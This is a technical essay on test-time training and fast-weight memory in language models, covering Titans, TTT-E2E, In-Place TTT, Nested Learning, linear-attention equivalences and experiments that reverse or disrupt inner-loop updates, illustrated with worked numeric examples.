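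Attention over a limited window is the short-term memory, because it models relations between nearby tokens accurately but can't reach far back. The network with weights W is the long-term memory, because it keeps storing information from the text in its weights and can retain it from far outside the window. Persistent memory is a set of trained vectors that the model places in front of every input. These vectors are fixed after training, so they don't depend on the text. Behrouz and colleagues intend them to hold knowledge of how to do the task.

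In one version of the architecture, the model splits a document into segments and uses each segment to query the long-term memory. It puts the persistent vectors and the retrieved vectors in front of the segment and runs attention over all of them. The output of attention then updates the memory. When the question about Anna arrives on page forty, the query could retrieve a vector for Rome, and attention could use it or ignore it. A second version runs the memory alongside attention and combines their outputs, and a third places the memory before attention in the stack. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without attention, because they reasoned that a real memory system should still work when another is missing.

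"Long-term" here means long compared with the attention window. Irie and Gershman describe the same kind of state as short-term memory. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author as *Titans*, does too when it introduces fast-weight matrices. The state is emptied at the end of each document, whereas human long-term memory persists. The names describe roles within one model fairly well, but they aren't evidence that the state resembles human long-term memory, because Behrouz and colleagues chose them partly by analogy with it.

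### Training on the next word

In all of these layers the error is internal, because the slow weights produce the value that the state has to return. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, removed that feature. Their model, TTT-E2E, reads a token, predicts the next one and computes the loss used in ordinary training:

ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ)

where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then changes some of its own weights to reduce that loss. In effect the model just continues its training on the user's document.

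A transformer without attention layers illustrates the idea. Normally, it predicts each token from the previous one alone. If it also takes a gradient step after each prediction, it can use information from earlier tokens. It predicts the second token from the first, then updates its weights based on the error. The updated weights contain some information about the first token, which can affect the prediction of the third.

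The simplest way to build such a system is to train a network normally and then keep updating it during use, a method people had tried for years under the name dynamic evaluation. In the toy network, it barely beat having no memory at all. Tandon and colleagues then changed the outer loop to train the starting weights for low loss after the inner updates rather than before them, and the toy network did almost as well as one with full attention. The architecture and inner loss were the same, so the gain came from training the starting weights to be updated. It is therefore hard to credit the inner loop alone for what the model learns from a document.

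The full model keeps attention but restricts it to a window of about 8,000 tokens. It updates only the MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks, about once every 1,000 tokens. Embeddings, normalisation and attention stay frozen in the inner loop because changing them there made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed at inference, to protect what the model learned in training.

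At about 500 tokens a page, Anna's address is only in the attention window for the first couple of pages. The model then takes a gradient step on the batch that contains the address, after which it may be stored in both the window and the weights. From about page seventeen, the window no longer covers the address, so if the model can still recall it on page twenty, it does so mainly from the weights of the updated MLPs.

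Each TTT layer has its own loss and can reduce it whether or not this helps the final prediction. TTT-E2E instead has one loss at the end of the network, so a weight changes only to the extent that changing it would have made the actual text more probable. Tandon and colleagues complain that the key-value objective has led many people to think of test-time training as memorisation, and they take their results to show that it needn't store key-value pairs at all.

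The training target is external only while the model is reading someone else's text. When the model generates text, it also takes a gradient step on each full batch of tokens it produces, so during a long answer it trains on its own output. If it has written that Anna lives in Lisbon, the update makes that sentence more probable, whether or not it is true.

Using the model's own layers also allows a much larger state. In a model with 760 million parameters, TTT-E2E updates 88 million of them. An intermediate design, which updated small networks in every block, had a state of 18 million parameters.

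### Rewriting a layer the model already has

TTT-E2E is slow to train because its outer loop computes gradients of gradients. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *In-Place Test-Time Training* to be added to an existing language model with modest further training. They also chose to adapt MLP blocks, reasoning that these already store general knowledge, but they update only the last matrix in each adapted block.

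An MLP block in a current language model first turns a token's vector into a longer vector z, using two matrices that Feng and colleagues leave frozen. It then multiplies z by a final matrix W. In their scheme z is the key. The value v is a trained mixture of the embeddings (the initial vectors) of tokens that come shortly after the one that produced z. The model processes a chunk of text with the current W, and only then, when it has the following tokens to hand, adds the new associations:

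W ← W + b∑vzᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens in the chunk. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

Looking ahead helps, for example, when a name is repeated. Suppose a document introduces Anna Rossi, and many pages later the word "Anna" appears again. If the matrix has stored the embedding of "Rossi" under the key for "Anna", the model can retrieve it and predict the surname. Storing the embedding of "Anna" there would not help, because the model already has that word as input. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that different words have nearly orthogonal embeddings and that only the earlier "Anna" has a key resembling the current one. The update then raises the score of the correct next word if the target is the next word, but leaves that score almost unchanged if the target is the current word.

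The proof is weaker evidence against other TTT layers than it may seem, because it only covers a target that is just the embedding of the current word. In a TTT layer, trained slow weights produce the values. After the first layer, these weights act on vectors that already contain information about neighbouring words, so a key could represent "the word after Anna" and its value "Rossi".

In-Place TTT uses the additive rule, which has no error term, because its loss is the negative similarity −vᵀWz. It changes the weights in which ordinary training stored general knowledge, but the rule doesn't depend on what those weights contain. TTT-Linear corrects its errors, but only in a matrix that serves as a layer's memory. Anyone who wants to call one of these processes learning has to decide whether it matters more which weights change or how they are updated.

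### Frequencies in place of two phases

By this point it is hard to separate a training phase, when weights change, from an inference phase, when only activations change. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues propose dropping the distinction. They describe each component of a model by its update frequency, the number of times it changes per unit of time, where one unit is an update on one data point. Components with the same frequency belong to the same level, unless one must be computed before the other, in which case the one computed first ranks as faster. Each level has its own stream of data and its own objective.

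On this scale, an ordinary transformer at inference has only the two extremes. Its MLP weights have frequency zero. Attention has infinite frequency because it computes a fresh solution from its stored keys and values for each query, without updating any parameters step by step. Fast weights that change at every token and MLPs that change every thousand tokens both fall between these extremes.

Behrouz and colleagues conclude that pre-training is in-context learning with an extremely long context. They consider "test-time training" a potentially misleading name for in-context learning that stores its results in parameters. In their view, people see a boundary between training and use because nothing passes from the fast levels of a deployed model to the slow ones. They compare such a model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and follows the present moment but can't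 form new long-term memories.

They also designed a memory on this principle, the Continuum Memory System, which is a chain of MLP blocks that each have their own update interval. One block might update every hundred tokens and the next every ten thousand (these numbers are only illustrative). If a fast block overwrites something, a slower one may still have it. Forgotten knowledge can also return to the fast block, because the outer loop trains the blocks' starting weights.

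The proposal describes the in-between cases better than a two-way split does, but update frequency doesn't specify how long a change lasts, which also matters for memory. Suppose two copies of a model update their MLPs every thousand tokens, but only one returns to its starting weights after each document. After a year, that copy has kept nothing from its reading, while the other may have kept a good deal. *Nested Learning* itself includes a version of the memory in which each block returns to its starting weights when its context ends, so a description of a model should include both how often its weights change and how long the changes last. The method doesn't require a reset. Tandon and colleagues mention a robot controller that trained itself on its video stream and improved much more when its developers left out the reset.

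### Starting weights and a change

The starting weights make it hard to say what kind of memory the state is. Behrouz and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two transformer blocks that differ in one matrix. Training sets the matrix's starting values in both blocks. In the first, the matrix is an ordinary MLP weight and stays fixed during inference, while in the second the model adds vkᵀ to it at every token. Before the first token arrives, both matrices are therefore slow weights.

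We can write the second matrix at any moment as

Wₜ = W₀ + Dₜ

where W₀ comes from the outer loop and D, the change, begins at zero for each sequence. A query then returns W₀q + Dₜq, a part that depends on training and a part that depends on the current document. It's tempting to call W₀ the model's long-term knowledge and D its record of the text, but whether D can stand on its own depends on the update rule.

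Suppose W₀ has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), so that it returns (1, 1) for Anna's key (1, 0). This might be a rough guess, learned in training, about where the people in such documents live. The document now supplies the value (3, 1) for Rome. Under the delta rule with b = 1, the gap is (2, 0), and D becomes the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). The full matrix, W₀ + D, now returns (3, 1). D alone returns (2, 0), which is the difference between the value in the document and the value W₀ returned, and doesn't represent Rome or any other place. If W₀ had already returned (3, 1), reading the sentence would have left D at zero.

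Under an additive rule, such as the one in In-Place TTT, D would receive all of (3, 1) whatever W₀ contained. One could then read the document's contribution from D without knowing W₀, but the full matrix would return (4, 2), the sum of the expectation and the report.

In either case the layer uses only the sum, W₀ + D. A researcher who has saved W₀ can subtract it, but after the first few writes W has no separate entries for knowledge from training and for the document. With a two-layer state, even the output no longer splits into a part from W₀ and a part from D, because the output of a nonlinear network with weights W₀ + D is not the sum of its outputs with W₀ and D alone.

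Forgetting in Titans also shrinks the starting weights' contribution, because the gate multiplies the whole of W by a. The reset then restores these trained weights as well as erasing the record. A designer could instead apply the gate to D alone, so that forgetting would return the model to its starting weights.

The table sets out the choices that separate these designs.

| Design | What the inner loop updates | Inner loss | How often | Reset |
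|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear | A matrix in each TTT layer | Squared error between f(k) and v | Every token, with gradients in batches of 16 | To trained starting weights, before each sequence |
| TTT-MLP | A two-layer network in each TTT layer | Squared error between f(k) and v | Every token, with gradients in batches of 16 | To trained starting weights, before each sequence |
| Titans | A memory network of one or more layers, and its momentum | Squared error between f(k) and v | Every token, with gradients in chunks | To trained starting weights, when the context ends |
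| TTT-E2E | One MLP in each of the last quarter of the blocks | Negative log probability of the actual next token | About every 1,000 tokens | To trained starting weights, before each sequence |
| In-Place TTT | The last matrix of existing MLP blocks | Negative similarity to a mixture of the tokens that follow | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens | To the trained matrix, before each sequence |
| Continuum Memory System | A chain of MLP blocks | The loss for the task, which for text is next-token prediction | At a different interval for each block | In the nested version, when a block's own context ends |

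## Learning without changing the weights

These designs all rewrite numbers that their designers call weights. But a model that only stores activations can sometimes produce the same outputs, and a network whose weights never change can run a learning algorithm. Researchers have also described the ordinary transformer, which has frozen weights, as a network whose weights change with every prompt. Whether a model's "weights" change as it processes input therefore depends partly on how we describe the computation.

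### A matrix and a list with the same outputs

Suppose a model with the additive rule stores the value (3, 1) at the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 0) at the key (0.6, 0.8). The two outer products add up to a matrix with rows (6, 4) and (1, 0). The query (1, 0) returns (6, 1).

Another model keeps the two pairs in a list instead of building a matrix. When a query arrives, the model takes its dot product with each key to measure how well they match, which gives 1 for the first key and 0.6 for the second. It then multiplies each value by its key's score and adds the results: 1 × (3, 1) + 0.6 × (5, 0) = (6, 1).

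The fast-weight model and the list give the same output for every query q, although the first changes its weights and the second only stores activations. Irie and Gershman put the keys in the columns of a matrix K and the values in the columns of a matrix V. They write the list's output as V(Kᵀq) and the fast-weight model's as (VKᵀ)q, which differ only in where the brackets go. They trace this algebra to work by Aizerman and colleagues in 1964.

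The delta rule has a list form too, in which each key is paired with a correction instead of a value. After Anna moves from Rome to Lisbon, the list contains (3, 1) and then (−3, 1), both at the key (1, 0). They add up to (0, 2), the value for Lisbon. The model can compute each correction from the earlier items in the list, so it doesn't need the matrix.

The argument that fast weights are just stored activations also applies to slow weights. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) showed that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as its initial weights plus a list of all its training inputs, each paired with an error signal. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) states that such layers "effectively memorize their experienced error patterns". The list version of a large model would be impractical, because the initial weights alone take up as much space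 as the trained ones and the list grows with every training example.

The two stores differ in size and content even when their outputs are equal. With keys and values of 100 numbers each, the list is as large as a 100-by-100 matrix after 50 tokens, and it keeps growing. The list also contains information that the matrix has lost. Storing (6, 1) at (1, 0) and (4, 0) at (0, 1) would have produced the same matrix as the original two pairs, so you can't tell which pairs were stored from the matrix alone.

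The extra information in the list is useful only if the model reads it in the right way. Irie and Gershman point out that without the softmax, even an endlessly growing list is no more powerful than the fixed-size matrix. If we multiply the two matches, 1 and 0.6, by 10 and then apply the softmax, we get proportions of about 0.98 and 0.02. The output is then roughly (3.04, 0.98), close to the value stored at the matching key, whereas the additive matrix returned (6, 1) for the same query. The equivalence therefore doesn't hold for the standard transformer, which uses a softmax.

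### Learning in a loop of activations

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate most of the weight-changing learning algorithms then in use. They concluded that a system may show learning behaviour without any change in its synapses, contrary to the usual view at the time that a neural network learns by changing its connections.

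A toy network shows how this is possible. It has to learn the function y = 2x from examples, and it carries a single activation, w, round a loop from each step to the next. At each step, fixed connections compute w + b(y − wx)x and send the result back round the loop. If w starts at 0, b is 0.5 and the network keeps receiving the example x = 1, y = 2, then w becomes 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and gradually approaches 2. This is the delta rule again. The number w multiplies the input, as a weight would, but it is a signal in a loop, and no connection has changed. (A conventional network would have to approximate the multiplications, which is one reason to expect an approximation rather than an exact copy.)

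Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, described how the weights of such networks encode a learning algorithm and the loops hold what the network has learned. They compared this storage to short-term memory.

Someone had to design those networks. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent to find the learning algorithm itself. Earlier attempts to do this relied on evolutionary search, which restricted them to small models. The outer loop trains a recurrent network on many sequences, each made of examples from a different function. With each example, the network also receives the correct answer to the previous one. To predict well, it must use the early examples to identify the function. After training, the weights are frozen, but the network can still learn a new function by changing its activations.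 In one test, a long short-term memory network could learn any function from a set of two-dimensional quadratic functions after 30 examples.

A fast-weight model also fits this description, since its slow weights are frozen and only its recurrent state changes. Irie and Gershman note that flattening the state matrix into a long vector would make the additive model a recurrent network with a linear update. Storing the same 10,000 numbers as a column instead of a square would not change Anna's stored address.

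### A gradient step inside attention

Transformers have no loop of this kind, but von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can have the effect of a training step. The construction, described earlier with the additive rule, sets each value to the error of a starting model W₀ on one example. Each token contains an input x and its correct output y, and the keys and queries pick out x. The layer adds up the errors, weighted by how well each key matches the query, and multiplies the total by η/N, where η is the step size and N is the number of examples. The negative of this result is the change in the prediction that one gradient step would cause.

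Take y = 2x again, with the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of zero and a step size of 0.4. One step of gradient descent on the average of half the squared errors changes the weight by 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, so the trained model predicts 6 for the input 3. The attention layer compares the query 3 with the two keys and gets matches of 3 and 6. After the sign change, it outputs 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. The predictions are the same, but the attention layer never computes the number 2, which is the weight that gradient descent would have learned. (I.e. one step is enough here only because the step size suits these examples perfectly.)

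The construction works only if the attention has no softmax and each token contains both an input and its target. The keys and values must also exclude the query token, unless the starting model's weights are close to zero.

Training does find this solution, at least on simple tasks. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers on random linear functions of ten inputs, with ten examples of each function. The trained layers made nearly the same predictions as a step of gradient descent, and their weights matched the construction after accounting for equivalent scalings. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) explains this result by proving that, on suitable linear-regression data, a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one gradient step. Deeper models outperformed plain gradient descent by also correcting for the curvature of the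 loss. Von Oswald and colleagues also found evidence that trained transformers can first combine separate inputs and targets into the kind of token the construction requires, but they expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Whether trained language models do this

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that such results show what a transformer could do but are poor evidence of what language models do. The transformers in the earlier experiments trained only on sequences of examples from the same kind of task they were tested on. Language models train on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerges during that training.

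One of the weaker objections concerns sparsity. Shen and colleagues calculated that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, the construction would need more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. The real matrices are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match their construction, and dense matrices can have a sparse product.

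The order of the examples is a more serious problem. A gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result whatever order the examples are in, but a language model's predictions depend on their order in the prompt. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied more than they did after training on the examples one at a time. This is good evidence against batch gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every error-correcting rule. The delta rule depends on order by design, since the matrix should return Lisbon if the document mentions Lisbon last.

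Shen and colleagues also compared prompting a model with training it on the same examples, across four text-classification datasets. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between a prompted model and a trained one than between two prompted models given the examples in different orders. When the task was to sort news stories by topic, training on eight examples gave 42 percent accuracy. Training took 512 examples to reach 69 percent, about what prompting achieved with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model may recognise the task from the examples and draw on what it already knows about it.

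These comparisons cover training either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer. They can't rule out a small inner model somewhere in the activations, because testing every candidate wasn't feasible, and Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis. DeltaNet and TTT layers do take a gradient step, because their designers built it in, but it is still uncertain how much that step contributes to the model's performance.

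### Context as a change of weights

Another result applies to ordinary softmax attention, whatever the model learned in training. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 5, and some context raises that input from 2 to 3. The output rises from 10 to 15. Leaving the input at 2 and changing the weight to 7.5 would give the same output.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, applied this idea to a transformer block, where attention feeds into an MLP. Let a be the vector that attention produces for the current token without the context, let c be the vector it produces with the context, and let W be the first matrix of the MLP. The block gives the same output without the context if we add to W the matrix

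M = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because Ma = W(c − a), so (W + M)a = Wc. M is an outer product, like a single write to a fast-weight matrix. (Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, the simplest case of a low-rank matrix.) Of all the matrices that would make the MLP receive the right signal, it makes the smallest change to W. Real blocks also add the attention output directly to the block's output, so they need a second correction, to a bias vector.

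The identity is exact, and it holds in practice. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that outputs computed the two ways agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result to any token position and any block. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended it to the designs behind current open models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). They prompted versions of Google's Gemma 3 to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With changed weights and no prompt, the models made almost exactly the same predictions.

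But a and c both depend on the current token, so M does too. In the example with single numbers, another query might have an input of 4, which the context raises to 5. The weight would then have to be 6.25 instead of 7.5. With vectors, the change for one query has no effect on a query whose a is at right angles to the first query's a. Dherin and colleagues say that the update has to be recomputed for every new token, and Goldwaser and colleagues recomputed theirs at each step of the forecast. To do this, they first ran the model with the full context and recorded the output of every layer. The changed weights therefore couldn't have replaced reading the prompt, because computing them required it.

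The transformer still keeps information from the prompt in the key-value cache, not in its MLP weights. The weight update is a way of describing the cache's effect on one token. Dherin and colleagues call it implicit because the hardware never carries it out.

The identity also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so on its own it can't be evidence of learning. Dherin and colleagues show that the successive weight changes have the form of gradient descent as the context gets longer, but they acknowledge that any sequence of additive updates can take that form. Their better evidence comes from a transformer trained on linear regression, where the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual training on the same examples and reduced the error in a similar way.

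A lasting change to the weights is possible. Dherin and colleagues computed a separate weight change for each of up to 100 queries, then fitted a single matrix to them, which they call a thought patch. In a one-layer model, the patch became a good approximation for new queries too as the number of fitted queries grew. A model that kept the patch would have some information about the context in its weights, but someone would have to calculate the patch and add it.

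Linear attention is different because the context contributes Σvkᵀ times the query to the attention output. The sum Σvkᵀ is the additive fast-weight matrix, and it is the same for every query. Only the equivalent change to the MLP has to be recomputed for each token.

### What relabelling leaves unchanged

Suppose the power fails while a model is on page twenty of the document about Anna. The slow weights are on disk, but for the model to continue from that point, the engineers also need to have saved the matrix for a DeltaNet, the activations in the loop for a conventional recurrent network, or the key-value cache for a transformer. This is true whether the saved numbers are called weights or activations. Saving the transformer's implicit weight change for the last token wouldn't help, because the next token needs a different one.

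Calling a state "weights" or "activations" also doesn't affect how long its contents last. Anna's address stays in the DeltaNet until later writes damage it or the reset erases it, and it would last just as long if the engineers flattened the matrix and called it an activation vector. An implicit weight change, despite its name, applies to only one token and then has to be replaced.

Engineers can also test how the matrix affects later outputs. Suppose they restart the DeltaNet with a matrix from another copy, which read the same document except that Anna had moved to Lisbon. If the matrix stores her address, the model should now answer "Lisbon" on page forty, and its answers about people with very different keys should hardly change. By contrast, copying the implicit change for a token on page twenty into a transformer's MLP would not give the transformer a usable record of Anna's address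 for page forty.

Relabeling a machine's parts doesn't change these facts, but they can differ between two machines with the same outputs. The matrix and the list, for example, produce the same outputs but take up different amounts of space and preserve different details of the text. Anyone who places beliefs in weights and thoughts in activations therefore has to say which of these facts the distinction is based on. Otherwise, flattening a matrix into a vector would be enough to turn a belief into a thought.

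## Experiments that change or reverse the inner update

A TTT layer trains a small model to return each token's value when given its key. If this is how the layer remembers a document, a worse fit to these key-value pairs should make the whole language model worse. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) made the fit worse, and their models did about as well as before. They concluded that such layers don't memorise at test time.

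That conclusion is too broad, because the idea that a layer memorises key-value pairs combines three claims: the state retains information from the text, it does so by fitting the stated inner loss, and the model retrieves the information by matching a query to a key. A layer could retain a lot of information without depending on the stated loss.

### Interfering with the inner loop

Liu and colleagues used two existing designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT, introduced in *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), updates its fast weights once per large chunk of tokens. Liu and colleagues trained a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, and a smaller LaCT model that uses two photographs of a scene to predict the view from another camera position. ViTTT is an image classifier from *ViT³* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025).

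In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had the layers use gradient ascent, which raises the inner loss instead of lowering it. They trained these models from scratch, so the slow weights could adapt to the change. In another experiment, the layers read from memory with each token's key instead of its query.

| Inner loop | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | View prediction, decibels (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
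|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Reversed gradient | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

(A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The decibel figure measures how closely a predicted image matches the real one.)

Liu and colleagues also ran extra gradient steps on each chunk in trained LaCT models, without retraining them. The inner loss usually fell, as expected, but the models' predictions got steadily worse. The researchers then plotted the keys and queries of a trained view-prediction model and found that the two groups hardly overlapped, so the memory learns from one kind of input and is then applied to another.

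### The layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about any inner model whose final layer is linear and has no bias (a constant added to the output). Such a model can be written as

f(x) = Wφ(x)

where W is the final matrix and φ stands for all the earlier layers. Let r be the derivative of the inner loss with respect to the output of f. By the same calculation as for the delta rule, the gradient for W is rφ(k)ᵀ, so a step of size b adds the outer product uφ(k)ᵀ to W, where u = −br. After t tokens the matrix is

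Wₜ = W₀ + u₁φ₀(k₁)ᵀ + … + uₜφₜ₋₁(kₜ)ᵀ

The subscripts on φ are needed because the inner loop may change the earlier layers too. The layer's output for a query q is then

yₜ = W₀φₜ(q) + Σ uᵢ[φᵢ₋₁(kᵢ) · φₜ(q)]

This is a sum of vectors u, each weighted by how well a processed key matches the processed query. It has the form of attention without the softmax, with u as the value. Momentum only changes how much weight each u receives.

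The theorem is correct but uses "linear attention" loosely. In ordinary linear attention, a layer computes its keys and values from the current token's vector alone, whereas here both φ and u can depend on everything the layer has processed so far. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the output is no longer a simple weighted sum over the history once the earlier layers change too.

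The equivalence is much closer if the inner loop updates only W, because φ then stays fixed. This restriction also improved the language model's perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Liu and colleagues then removed weight normalisation, the hidden layer, learned step sizes and momentum one after another, which left perplexity almost unchanged at 15.97. Removing the last component, gradient orthogonalisation, turned the layer into standard linear attention and raised perplexity to 16.80.

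They report that the full model beats linear attention by 0.87, but that is the gap between linear attention (16.80) and their best variant (15.93). The original LaCT beat linear attention by only 0.37, so most of its components do seem unnecessary for this task. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) also found that deeper inner models did worse than a single layer in their language experiments.

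Orthogonalisation is an exception. LaCT does it with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of the different directions in an update. If a chunk contains one association ten times and an unrelated one once, plain addition would write the first ten times as strongly, whereas Muon writes both at about the same strength. That could help a memory keep a fact the text mentions only once, such as Anna's address, although Liu and colleagues didn't test why it helps.

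Muon is also the component their rewriting handles worst. Their formula for LaCT applies Muon to each pair separately and then adds the results, which in this example would bring back the ratio of ten to one. LaCT applies Muon to the whole chunk's update, so the strength of one write depends on the other pairs in the chunk, which doesn't happen in ordinary linear attention.

### What a reversed gradient stores

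All the models that Liu and colleagues tested use the dot-product loss, −vᵀf(k), rather than squared error. With this loss, u is bv, and reversing the gradient turns it into −bv.

Suppose the state is a matrix of zeros, b = 1, and the layer writes the value for Rome, (3, 1), at the key (1, 0). Reading with that key gives (3, 1) after a normal step and (−3, −1) after a reversed step, so a reversed memory can contain the same facts as the original with the sign flipped. A later layer can correct the sign by multiplying by −1, or the slow weights can learn to produce (−3, −1) as the value for Rome, so that the reversed step stores (3, 1).

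(In LaCT's language model the correction must be a bit more complicated, because ordinary attention over nearby tokens uses the same values and the layer adds the two outputs. Negating the values would therefore also negate the output of attention, and other weights would have to compensate.)

Liu and colleagues give essentially the same explanation, that the model learns to compensate for the reversed sign. If so, the reversed model may be storing its pairs as well as the original does, and its inner loss is high only because the loss compares the reading with a value of the opposite sign. The experiment is good evidence that we can't tell from the label "value" what the memory ends up holding, but it gives little reason to think the memory holds nothing.

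Squared error is different, because the update also depends on what the matrix already returns. For a key of length 1, a reversed delta-rule step gives

Wₜk = (1 + b)Wₜ₋₁k − bv

where the normal rule has (1 − b)Wₜ₋₁k + bv. Negating the values fixes the second term but not the first. Take b = 1 and let the slow weights negate every value. Writing Rome and then Lisbon, (0, 2), at the same key leaves (6, 4), which is twice Rome plus Lisbon, while the normal rule leaves (0, 2). The reversed rule amplifies the old address just when the model should replace it. Training might limit the damage with small steps or strong forgetting, but it couldn't restore the replacement by changing a sign.

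Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans, which does use squared error, but they haven't tested this. Their theorem covers this case, with u = b(v − Wφ(k)). The "value" in the linear attention is then a correction, as in the list form of the delta rule, so the layer still corrects errors when it is rewritten as linear attention.

They also excluded end-to-end methods such as TTT-E2E, whose inner loss is the error in predicting the actual next token. In these methods, a small reversed step would make the text the model has just processed less probable. The slow weights can't compensate by redefining the target, because the target is a token in the document.

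### How much the inner loss matters

Tang and colleagues compared squared-error and dot-product losses in otherwise identical models. Over five training runs at 410 million parameters, the average prediction loss was 2.7954 with squared error and 2.7934 with the dot product, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Error correction therefore had no measurable benefit on ordinary text. But these models computed their updates in chunks of 256 tokens, and a layer can't correct one value with another from the same chunk. The result might be different for a DeltaNet that updates at every token.

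The choice of loss can still matter a great deal, as absolute error shows. This loss adds up the sizes of the gaps without squaring them, so its gradient contains only the sign of each gap. If the memory returns zeros, the values (3, 1) and (0.2, 5) therefore cause the same update. Absolute error did worst in both sets of comparisons. In Tang and colleagues' 410-million-parameter models it raised the prediction loss to 2.97, and in Han and colleagues' image classifier it reduced accuracy to 76.5 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for squared error and 78.9 percent for the dot product.

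Han and colleagues point to the outer loop, where ordinary training gets no signal about how to improve the slow weights that produce v if a small change in v doesn't change the update. Tang and colleagues suggest that the write itself is weaker. Both explanations are compatible with a memory that needs detailed information about v but doesn't need to minimise its stated loss.

The extra steps lowered the inner loss but made predictions worse. The dot-product loss has no minimum, so a second step on the same key-value pair can lower it further while the reading overshoots the value. LaCT rescales its weights after each update, which keeps them from growing without limit, but extra steps can still give the newest chunk a larger share of the memory and leave less for older ones.

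The slow weights had also been trained with only the original number of steps. Han and colleagues trained separate image models with one, two and three passes of inner training, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.9 to 79.1 and 79.2 percent. With four passes, training became unstable. More inner training can therefore help a little if the outer loop prepares the model for it. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute the damage in their experiment to a mismatch between training and use, so it is only weak evidence against memorisation.

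### Whether the state retains anything

A simpler reason why reversing the update might do no harm is that the language model may hardly use its fast weights. LaCT also has attention over a window of recent tokens, which may be enough for most predictions. Tang and colleagues trained LaCT models with and without the TTT part, using a window of 512 tokens. The model with 160 million parameters did slightly better without it, with a loss of 2.777 instead of 2.798. At 930 million parameters, the two versions were practically tied.

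This doesn't show that the fast weights contributed nothing in Liu and colleagues' larger model. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger fast-weight state improved LaCT's language predictions, and that the benefit grew with the length of the text. But Liu and colleagues' tables don't include the comparison we would most like to see, which is their larger model with its updates switched off. We therefore don't know how much a bad update could have reduced performance.

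View prediction is a better test because attention in that version of LaCT only operates within a single image. When the model predicts a new view, it starts from the camera position alone, so anything it uses from the two photographs has to come through the fast weights. The reversed model scored 25.85 decibels, compared with 25.94 for the original. It could hardly have scored this well without retaining a lot about the photographs, so I think this experiment is better evidence for a memory than against one.

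The evidence for Titans is on a smaller scale. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version of the model, whose designers hadn't released any code. They had to guess at several details, including the number of attention heads and layers and whether predictions should come from every chunk or only the last. They mainly tested the design that feeds retrieved memories into attention, on sequences of 128 to 512 items, far shorter than the long documents Titans was meant for.

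Their version didn't always beat standard models, but the memory usually improved on attention alone. One task was to predict the next film a user would watch. The full design raised the score for how highly the model ranked the right film from 0.34 to 0.44, just short of a standard recommender's 0.45. In a test of filling in missing words in news articles, removing the memory reduced accuracy from 5.5 to 5.2 percent. A memory without attention slightly outperformed two standard models at forecasting temperatures but didn't match the original paper's results.

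Attention in these models covers only one chunk at a time, often 32 tokens, so it makes sense that a memory carrying information between chunks would help. But the comparison removes the whole memory module, including its trained starting weights, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit comes from updating the memory during use.

Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of a trained model and kept updating only the memory, using its own key-value loss. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen slow weights no longer suited the changing memory. This differs from reading one document, where the outer loop has prepared the model for the updates. Still, the result suggests that fitting the inner loss for longer doesn't improve the model, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues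 found when they added steps.

### Whether reading depends on matching keys

A layer can still retrieve what it stored when keys replace queries, because it still matches the key it reads with against the stored keys. If the question about Anna on page forty produces a key similar to the one under which the layer stored her address, reading with that key will find the address. The experiment shows that these models don't need separate queries, but it doesn't show that they don't look anything up.

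Liu and colleagues expected the swap to be disastrous in standard attention because each token would mostly match itself. LaCT's language model avoids this because it reads from the fast weights before writing the current chunk to them, so a token's own key-value pair isn't stored yet when the token reads.

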